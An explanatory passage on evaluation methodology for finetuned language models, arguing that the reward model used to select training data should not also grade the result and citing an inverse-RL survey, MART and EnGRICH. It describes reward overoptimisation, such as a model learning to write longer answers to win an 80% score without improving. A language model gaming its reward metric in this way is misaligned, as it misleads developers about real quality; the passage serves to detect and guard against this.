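The reward model that selected the training data should not also be used to judge whether training worked. Finetuning teaches the language model to write what that reward model scores highly, so the score will usually rise whether or not the answers improve. For example, if the reward model measured only length, a language model trained on its best-of-4 choices could have a win rate of up to 80% by that measure, even if its answers had only become longer.

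The survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes the gap between the optimised reward model's score and a separate reference model's score as a measure of overoptimisation. Developers can see this gap only if they keep a second scorer out of training. In *MART*, for instance, safety improved much more when rated by the reward model that had selected the data than when rated by human judges.

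*EnGRICH* (2026) follows this practice when comparing reward models in reinforcement learning. Its four training runs differ only in the reward model, and the evaluators are independent of all four. A comparison of scoring rules for finetuning can use the same design.

The judge from the test before training is not fully independent either if its ratings decided which reward model to use. A developer who tries ten reward models and keeps the one this judge rates highest has also selected for the judge's errors. The final grade should come from people, or from a judge that was not used to choose the reward model, on prompts outside the training data.
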